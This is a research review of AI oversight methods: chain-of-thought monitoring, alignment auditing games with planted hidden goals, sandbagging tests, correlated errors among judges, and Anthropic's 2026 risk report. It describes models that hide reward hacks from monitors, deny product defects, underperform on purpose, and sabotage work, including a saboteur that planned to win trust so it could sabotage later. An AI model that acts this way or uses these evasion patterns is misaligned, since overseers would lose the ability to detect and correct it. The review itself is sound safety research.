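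The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and are quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so these figures don't describe Argon itself. In the table, the first two measures are set to 100 at the start of training, and the third row is the second measure divided by the first.

| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
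|---|---|---|
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Terms per sign of hacking | 100 | 31 |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

An overseer who tracked hacking by searching the reasoning for such terms would have seen a 61% fall and concluded that the penalty was working. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of hacks rose at the same rate, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from 11 to 46.

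By the same calculation, the number of hacks that the reasoning did mention fell only from 89 to 80. The search terms declined much more sharply, perhaps because the model discussed each hack more briefly or stopped writing about hacks it had considered and rejected. A monitor that read for meaning would therefore have been less misleading than a keyword search.

If the overseer had caught every hack that the reasoning mentioned and no others, p would have fallen from 88.8% to 63.6%, and the smallest penalty that deters hacking would have risen from 13% to 57% of the gain. Either penalty would be easy to impose. But p would be zero for hacks that the reasoning didn't mention, so training would favour those hacks, just as it favoured the lies that Cundy and Gleave's detector missed.

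The penalty on reasoning probably caused the change, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty. But the evidence comes from one small run, and Google had to infer hacking from features of the solutions. The result agrees with earlier work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that monitors catch more reward hacking when they can read the reasoning, but that training a model against such a monitor can teach the model to hide its intentions and keep hacking.

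### Similar accidents with less visible effects

OpenAI made a similar mistake with several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Some of the AI graders that scored these models in training could see the models' reasoning. OpenAI found "no clear reductions" in monitorability afterwards but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment of OpenAI's analysis.

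OpenAI may have seen no effect like Google's because its training put less pressure on the reasoning. Google's run applied a penalty directly to the reasoning. OpenAI's graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and the grader in question scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes in the affected training.

Redwood Research mostly accepted OpenAI's conclusion but pointed out that a steady monitorability score could miss a narrow change in the model's reasoning. Suppose the model had mentioned a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of those episodes, and the grader had penalized it each time. This would affect only 15 episodes in every million (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times too high), but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Its score could stay the same because its reasoning about everything else hadn't changed.

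OpenAI's experiments are evidence against this possibility, because reasoning usually changed little even when training put pressure on more samples than it had in the released models. But OpenAI measured other properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, and rare statements about goals might change faster. Redwood Research estimated about a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed something of this kind.

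Training can change how a model reasons even when graders see only its final answers. A new model trained on an older model's outputs may also inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor.

### Model size, reasoning length and the monitor's effort

*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) introduced OpenAI's monitorability tests and examined how detection changes with scale. It found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A large model can solve a problem with less written reasoning than a small one, which leaves the overseer less to read. The study also found that a smaller model could match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor if it reasoned for longer, though this took more computing power overall.

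The study also had weak monitors oversee stronger models. The monitors did better when they reasoned for longer, and longer reasoning helped more when they could read the stronger model's reasoning. They improved further when they asked the model follow-up questions and read its reasoning about those. An overseer that is falling behind can therefore raise r, its chance of recognising what the reasoning reveals, without becoming as capable as the AI.

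A model that writes less reasoning is not always harder to monitor, though. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma, a variant of Google's Gemma model, wrote less reasoning than Gemma in all the monitorability tests but was about as easy to monitor. Researchers can now use the same tests to compare models from different developers. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* found that the Beam model matched GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size, on the process tests.

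Ordinary training can also change how much the reasoning reveals. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju trained two small models (1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters), rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. Monitorability often rose early, then levelled off or fell slightly. With maths alone, the average monitorability score (g-mean²) rose by 0.11 in the first 300 steps and then fell by 0.04. With a mixture of maths, code, science and instruction-following, it rose by 0.15 and then by another 0.09.

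The correlation between ability and monitorability was positive for some subjects and negative for others, and it differed between the models. Monitorability was consistently lower on harder test questions, where overseers most need the reasoning. However, these models were small and may be a poor guide to the largest ones.

### Training for more informative reasoning

If training can make reasoning less informative, it might also make it more so. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that helps to predict the model's own answer. For each prompt, the model writes several pairs of reasoning and answer. The reward for a pair is

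(1/length of answer) × log[P(answer after its own reasoning) / average P(answer after each sampled piece of reasoning)].

Suppose there are four pairs, and one answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 10% after each of the other three pieces of reasoning. The average is 27.5%, so the ratio of 80% to the average is about 2.9 and the reward is positive. If the reasoning is so vague that the answer is equally likely after all four pieces, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero.

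A model could exploit this reward by inventing a private code that links innocent-looking reasoning to bad answers. To discourage that, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning. They also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of the samples, so that training concentrates on the rest. The reward doesn't use any monitor's verdict, so it doesn't directly teach the model to evade a particular monitor.

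Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two models that earlier training had made hard to monitor. One, with 7 billion parameters, had learned to evade a monitor while writing programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The other, GPT-OSS-120B, acted as a customer-service agent. It had been trained on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects and warned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if the prompt described a defect and the agent denied it. The last column of the table shows the rate of bad behaviour multiplied by the share the monitor missed.

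| Model | Bad behaviour | Share of it that the monitor caught | Undetected bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% |
| Coding, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% |
| Customer service, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
| Customer service, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2% |

At first, the coding monitor flagged 2.9% of honest programs, more than the 1.4% of hacks it flagged, so no penalty could have deterred hacking. Afterwards, it flagged 3.9% of honest programs, and a penalty of about 1.9 times the gain from hacking would have been enough. Longer reasoning was not the main cause of the improvement. When the researchers rewarded only length, the coding model's reasoning grew to about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of hacks.

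Much of the benefit came from better behaviour. The coding model more often wrote reasoning that led to a correct program, and the share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The customer-service model improved less completely and still denied defects in 24.5% of cases, compared with 0.7% before it read the documents. Anwar and colleagues did not establish whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

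The method also partly reversed a more ordinary kind of damage, which comes from training models to reason briefly. Developers often do this because long reasoning is expensive. On difficult science questions, it lowered the rating of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning for completeness and readability from 3.79 to 3.48 on a 0-to-4 scale. The method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

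Fu and colleagues instead trained models to explain how something in the prompt had affected them. They tried three methods on three models, with three monitors. The average g-mean² rose in all 27 combinations, and a stricter version based on the lower bound rose in 26. The largest improvement was for Mistral Small 3.2, where the average rose from 0.46 to 0.76 and the stricter version from 0.37 to 0.62.

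An overseer might not want to use the reward that produced that improvement. A model scored 4 points if it gave the deceptive answer a prompt encouraged and explained in its reasoning that the prompt was the cause. It lost 2 points if it gave the deceptive answer without that explanation, and scored 0 if it neither deceived nor planned to. The reward therefore favored deception over honesty, as long as the model explained the deception in its reasoning. Such training could raise the number of lies as well as p, so an overseer would need to measure both.

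### Reasoning that leaves out what matters

A model can write clear reasoning that doesn't match what it does. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a model had to market a privacy app that secretly collected users' data. The prompt warned that the app might get fewer downloads if the description did not highlight privacy. In its reasoning, the untrained model rejected the pressure to put downloads ahead of honesty, but it then advertised the app as private anyway. Two of the three monitors never recognised the prompt's influence in four attempts, and the third did so once. An overseer who relied on the reasoning would have approved a deceptive answer and thought the model unusually principled.

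Omissions like this lower v even when nobody has trained the model to hide anything. They are less of a problem when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models have more difficulty evading a monitor on such tasks, because a model can't easily leave out a plan that it has to work out in writing.

That protection weakens as models become able to do more without written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues say recent frontier models already cast doubt on the future of this kind of monitoring. One model may have to write out its plan to complete a task that its successor can do without writing anything out, so v could fall as capability rises even if developers never penalise the reasoning.

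More capable models might also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI tested this by giving models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word. Most did poorly, even when told that someone was monitoring them. The Decoder reports that success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most below 10%. The same models followed comparable instructions about their final answers 38% to 69% of the time. In one example, GPT-5.2 was told not to write "XOR" but used the word, wrote that it had done so, and then used it four more times.

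Larger models had more control over their reasoning, but control fell when models reasoned for longer or had more training after the initial stage. The trend with capability is mixed, so the low scores may not last. Cheng found that Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled its reasoning better than any model available in October 2026, although the test did not exist when Google released the model. Anwar and colleagues note that Google's newer Argon usually writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when told to.

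A model's ability to follow instructions about its written reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, is only a rough guide to whether it can escape a monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared this kind of control with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on what the models had to control and which monitorability test the researchers used. Avoiding one word is also much easier than hiding a plan while still using the reasoning to carry it out.

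A more direct test is to tell a model to hide the relevant information and measure how much the monitor still catches. MonitorBench, the benchmark Fu and colleagues used, includes two such tests. In one, the model must leave out whatever influenced its decision, and in the other, it must avoid detection by a monitor. Fu and colleagues ran neither test on their retrained models, so the higher scores of those models apply only when a model is not trying to hide information.

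## AI-assisted audits of models with planted secrets

An audit examines a model as a whole, usually before release, whereas a monitor that reads the model's reasoning judges one answer at a time. Auditors question the model at length, test it in invented situations and, if the developer allows it, search its training data and internal state. They look for a goal or habit that the model conceals, and finding one also shows that any denials the model made of it were false.

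To measure how often audits succeed, researchers need models whose secrets they already know. In an auditing game, a red team gives a model a hidden goal or behaviour, and a blue team that doesn't know the secret tries to find it. The blue team's success rate is a loose estimate of the chance that a check finds the lie, which is one of the three factors in p. The estimate is loose because the games count secrets found rather than lies caught, and a model that denies having a planted secret may not believe it has one, in which case it isn't lying.

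### Four teams and one hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic had four blue teams audit one model. The red team had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. The model first learned from invented documents that reward models have 52 flaws, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate even where it doesn't belong. The red team then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general goal rather than just 47 separate habits. The red team also trained it not to admit any of this when questioned.

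| Team | Access | Hours until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but without sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Not found after 14 or more | 70 or more |

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into features, many of which a person can recognise, and shows which training texts activate each one. The single researcher on team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and saw a feature for flaws in reward models activate. That feature led the researcher to the invented documents, which made up only one in 10,000 of the training texts supplied. Team 3 wrote the openings of the model's answers, noticed that reward models kept coming up, and searched the training data for the term.

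Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviours. The model would list all 52 flaws for anyone who asked about the fictional Oxford study that had supposedly discovered them, but the team had no way of knowing to ask about it.

Three wins out of four overstates how reliable such audits are. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, and the organisers split it after a member in New York solved the game before most of the others, who were in California, had woken up. The training data also contained a written description of the secret. If a goal emerged from training without anyone describing it, auditors would have no such document to find.

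### Handing the audit to AI agents

Expert auditors are scarce, and nobody can play the same game twice. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, by Bricken and colleagues (2025), therefore used AI agents as auditors. The first agent played the game above with chat, data search and tools for inspecting the model's internals. It won only 13% of the time, and one weakness was that it tended to stick with an early hypothesis.

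When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would have a 43% chance of finding the right answer at least once (1 − 0.87⁴), though someone would have to recognise it. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the success rate on an unfamiliar secret may be lower than 42%.

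A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had described to it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that did not, and the failures clustered in a few subtle or rare behaviours. A third agent held hundreds of conversations, looking for anything worrying. It got models to show 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify them.

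### Fifty-six models trained not to confess

One hidden goal is too few to compare auditing methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, a model may slightly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, or give nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic.

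Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing an AI with the behaviour. At this stage, many models confessed when asked, on about 51% of test prompts for those trained on documents and about 9% for those trained on conversations.

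The researchers then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. An automated questioner drew confessions out of a model, and another model rewrote the answers to remove them. The milder training used only the rewritten answers. The stronger training also marked the original confessions as answers to avoid, and reduced confession rates to about 2% and 1%. Combining the two planting methods with the two kinds of training for each of 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

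The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then submitted up to ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. It made 16 attempts on every model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table gives some of the results, averaged over all 56 models.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of prompts in which the model continues plain text | 58.0% |
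| Batches in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Batches in which the model completes an answer begun for it | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with prompts the agent wrote itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated questioning tool | 30.9% |
| A version of the model whose activations were pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods work from outside the model. A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, and the agent receives all the replies. Tools that read or alter the model's internals helped only with the easiest targets, which had learned their secrets from documents and received the milder silencing. On those targets, five such tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On models that had received the stronger silencing, the tools lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points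 compared with chat alone.

The way the researchers trained the target mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of targets and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger silencing. The best tool reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall average of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the groups trained on conversations. A developer who tested that tool only on models trained on documents could easily and mistakenly believe that p was above 80%.

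These rates cannot be used directly in the break-even formula. An agent with ten guesses succeeds if any one of them is right, but a developer would be unlikely to retrain or withdraw a model based on ten guesses when nine may be wrong. The benchmark also provides no false positive rate, because all 56 models had planted secrets.

### Evidence that the auditor does not use

The benchmark's other main finding is that a tool can find the right evidence without improving the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

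Agents often didn't use good tools. The agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. An agent that had to write its own prompts succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the batch version reliably brought out.

Poor leads also drew agents away from good ones. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. They were better at spotting a model that gives in to users (41 of 64 runs, against 17 with chat alone) but worse at spotting one that withholds information to protect animals (37 of 64, against 60). The models pushed towards honesty reported faults they did not have, which agents then investigated.

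Other agents saw the evidence but misread it. One model, for example, becomes increasingly excited as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this behavior, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

A person reading the transcripts from an automated audit can sometimes catch saboteurs that its scores and summary miss. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release procedure on five models. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and two were harmless. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, along with average scores and a summary report. The scores and report exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours.

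The summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage. That evidence was lost when the agent condensed thousands of summaries into one report, because even the harmless models misbehaved erratically and raised the averages. The automated half of the audit missed two of the three saboteurs, even though the test was easy because they had not been trained to hide what they did.

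### Models that underperform on purpose

In a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues looked for models that hide what they can do (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that deliberately fails these tests could get weaker safeguards than it should. Failing on purpose misleads the overseer about the model's abilities, as a lie about them would, even though it isn't a statement.

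The red team built three harmless decoys and two models that underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. It trained the underperforming models to imitate a weaker model's answers so that their mistakes looked natural. It also gave models distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to question the five models and apply probes to their activations. It classified only one correctly, catching one underperformer but missing the other and wrongly accusing all three decoys. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it caught the underperformer it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly.

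In the first phase, the team flagged half of the guilty models and all of the innocent ones. Under the false-alarm condition, no penalty deters dishonesty when honest models are more likely to be flagged than dishonest ones. Five models are too few to establish a rate, and Taylor and colleagues don't give one. But this blue team faced innocent models designed to look guilty, which none of the earlier games included, and a detection rate measured without such models is weak evidence about deterrence.

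After training on a single correct worked example from the test in question, every underperformer showed its full ability. Some decoys improved too, which is why the method raised false alarms. An overseer who only wants to know what a model can do could train every model this way without deciding which ones had been holding back, but this shortcut doesn't work for lies about other things.

### What repeated audits do to p

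If one audit has a 20% chance of finding a secret, ten independent audits have a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Ignoring false alarms, the smallest penalty that deters falls from 4 times the gain to 0.12 times. If each audit wrongly accuses 5% of honest models and a single accusation triggers the penalty, ten audits wrongly accuse 40% of them. With these false alarms included, the required penalty still falls from 5.3 times the gain to 0.22 times, so repeating audits looks like an easy way for a weak overseer to compensate for its low detection rate.

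It works only if the audits fail independently. They would not if some secrets were impossible for any auditor to find and the chance of finding the others were high enough to keep the average at 20%.

| Secrets no auditor can find | Chance per audit of finding the others | One audit | Ten audits | Smallest penalty after ten audits, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 89% | 0.12 |
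| Half | 40% | 20% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Three quarters | 80% | 20% | 25% | 3.0 |

An overseer who knows only the average success rate of a single audit can't tell the three rows apart. In the last two, a hundred audits would find hardly more than ten audits would. If a model could choose its secret, or if training had pushed it towards secrets that pass audits, it would end up with one that nobody can find, and p would be zero.

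In AuditBench, an agent using only chat found the average behaviour 35.5% of the time. If every behaviour were that easy to find, ten independent attempts should find nearly all of them. But on one model that argues against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in only 1 of 16 attempts, and at that rate ten more attempts have about a 48% chance of at least one success. Using batches of part-written answers, the agent found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts, so one audit with this tool was much more likely to succeed than ten with chat alone.

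Small changes in what the auditor knows can matter as much. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for coding agents that cheat on impossible tasks. Showing the auditor records of the agent's past behaviour raised the average cheating score in every pairing of auditor and agent, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Most of the effect came from a short description of the test those records came from. Giving the auditor a real codebase to imitate, which should make the scenarios more convincing, cut the score in another pairing from 4.8 to 1.3. Neither addition had a consistent effect for two other kinds of misbehaviour. An overseer who used only the codebase version might have concluded that the agent rarely cheats, even after running it ten times.

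### How far AI auditors share their mistakes

In *SLMJury*, a panel that mixed models from different companies barely improved on the best single judge, and auditors may gain as little from mixing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out what this can achieve. If two checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of errors, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

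m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)].

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. They measured this in 15 open models that judged whether simple claims were true. When they used one kind of probe to read the verdicts from the models' activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

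The formula gives a similar answer for audits. Two auditors that each miss 80% of secrets would together find 36% if their misses were independent, 32% at a correlation of 0.26, and 30% at 0.36. Using a second auditor from a different model family would therefore raise the share found from 30% to 32%. Using one that misses 70% of secrets instead of 80% would raise it more.

Larger panels run into a ceiling. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation c, the number of independent votes they are worth is

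k / [1 + (k − 1)c].

With c at 0.39, nine judges provide as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found weaker dependence, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, but the dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier models.

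Overseers can detect some shared errors without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share at least one error. This check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, depending on the case. The check misses errors that both models make consistently, and a more capable model probably contradicts itself less.

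All three studies measured ordinary mistakes on fixed questions. An audit is an open-ended search, so two agents from the same family might look in different places, which would make their failures less alike than the mistakes in those studies.

### Auditors that improve along with the model

Developers hope that each new generation of models will supply better auditors for the next. If auditor and target gain equally in general capability, the gap between them stays the same, but p can still change. In Engels and colleagues' games, p rose or fell at a constant gap depending on which role gained more skill from each improvement in general capability. Nobody has measured how much skill auditors and targets gain from such improvements in audits.

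The existing success rates also come mostly from auditors more capable than their targets. Claude Haiku 4.5 is newer than Llama 3.3 70B and probably more capable, but it still missed most of the secrets when it could only chat with the target. The human teams in Marks and colleagues' game were experts studying a small model. None of these results shows how p changes when the auditor is less capable than the target.

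There is more evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as they improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between models' capability and the similarity of their errors, after correcting for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. If this trend extends to audits, each auditor could still have a 20% chance of success while the chance that at least one of ten succeeds falls from 89% towards 50%, as in the table above. An overseer who tracked only the success rate of single audits would not notice this decline.

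Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones, so an auditor and its target may share biases and goals as well as blind spots. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that AI monitors judge their own work leniently. In its experiments, models rated the correctness or risk of work presented either as an unlabelled proposal or as something they had just produced. An overseer can remove the label, but FAR.AI's test model approved its own harmful answers even without one. If the auditor and target had the same hidden goal, the auditor would have a reason to report nothing, and adding more copies of it would not raise p.

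An overseer can also narrow the gap by auditing a weaker imitation of the AI. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained fresh copies of Llama on the everyday answers of 14 AuditBench models. These students picked up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of denying it. When pressed to name a hidden goal, the original models confessed 22% of the time on average and the students 65%, with each student measured at the stage of training when it confessed most often. A second model, which was not told the secret, read three answers and identified at least the secret's subject in 78% of cases for the students and 38% for the originals.

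Students of a model with no planted secret almost never admitted to 12 of the 14 behaviours, so the training was not simply producing admissions. But they seemed to admit to the other two, self-promotion and fostering emotional attachment, up to 16.5% of the time.

The method is still untested for a widening gap between AI systems and their overseers, because the successful students were the same size as their teachers. Most of the gain disappeared when the student was a much smaller Llama, apparently because teacher and student must start from the same base model. The gain was also much smaller for models given AuditBench's stronger silencing training. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that this training had damaged the models' knowledge of their own behaviour, leaving little to pass on to the student.

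Some auditing tools may carry over from weaker models to stronger ones. *Value Probes* (2026) uses the target model's activations to estimate which lines of questioning are worth pursuing, and reports that this substantially improves audits. Researchers can fit these probes on data from smaller models before auditing a larger one.

### How planted secrets differ from acquired ones

Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 test models with their versions from before the special training. Even on unrelated text, the differences in activations revealed the subject of that training, and an agent with access to these differences identified the planted goal far better than one limited to conversation. The traces masked those of ordinary chat training. A goal that a model acquired gradually, from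 varied data, would leave much fainter traces. The study recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when making test models.

Training can leave accidental traces too. An error in the data for AuditBench's stronger silencing caused some of the original models to end their answers by inventing the user's next message. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the audits.

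In other respects, planted secrets may be harder to find. The red team trains the model directly to conceal, so the model doesn't need to think about concealment, and its written reasoning doesn't reveal the secret. A model that had developed a secret goal by itself might have to work out how to hide it, as one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs did. When an employee in a test scenario ordered the saboteur to release another model without permission, it refused, reasoning that the order might be a test and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom to sabotage later. The company would have wanted it to refuse, so only the reasoning showed the auditor that anything was wrong.

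## What laboratories have caught in practice, and how late

A laboratory monitoring its own models at work can count the lies it catches but not the ones it misses, because it doesn't know in advance what there is to find, as researchers do when they plant a secret in a model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's responses, or two in a million. The true rate depends on the share of dishonest responses the monitor catches. It is below 2.5 in a million if the monitor catches 80% of them, but could be as high as 200 in a million if it catches 1%.

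### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the dangers from the company's own models as of July. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) as low. The previous report had rated it very low, as the security blog ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

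The argument begins with Anthropic's view that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do serious harm unnoticed. The company also expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about.

Anthropic divides undetected misalignment into a pervasive kind, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, and a context-dependent kind, which would appear only in certain situations. It considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely because of its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad models, the training these models received, and its assessment of the finished models. It expects little harm from the context-dependent kind.

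The last step in the argument is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if the models were misaligned. Anthropic calls this likely for known or context-dependent misalignment but only "somewhat likely" for pervasive misalignment. In that worst case, the argument depends mostly on the models not being misaligned, and much of the evidence that they aren't is that nobody has found signs of misalignment.

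Anthropic says it could be wrong because its models may have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, or because their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

Some oversight was also missing for a time. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another disclosure that, in one instance, agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored. None of those agents' statements were checked, so p was zero for them regardless of how good the monitor was.

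### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

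They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The doubt about methods matters because a clean result is reassuring only to the extent that the assessment would have exposed a problem. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of severe hidden misalignment before any assessment. If the assessment would expose it 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If the assessment would expose it only 30% of the time, a clean result lowers it to about 7%. Auditing games, which used planted secrets, have produced success rates close to both figures. Anthropic's rating could therefore be correct even if the assessment behind it provides little support.

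METR agreed because missed lies matter less when a model couldn't do much damage with them. This protection shrinks as models improve, and it is becoming harder to check how much of it remains. In a preliminary evaluation in June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

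METR (2026) had already reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

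Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Anthropic's comments led to minor changes but did not alter any of the conclusions.

Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to give METR much more access. The journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported that, under an arrangement announced on October 15, six METR staff could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis. The arrangement would let outsiders examine the monitoring directly, though it was not a reply to the review, which METR published five days later.

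But better access won't by itself provide a way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

### Cases that came to light months later

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It indicated on a form that it might have information about one of the killings. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

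The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to CBS News in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was submitted. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

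Marking the tip as spam kept it from detectives, but the AI faced no consequence because nobody had traced the tip to Anthropic. The overseer that received the tip succeeded at the first two of the three factors that make up p and failed at the third.

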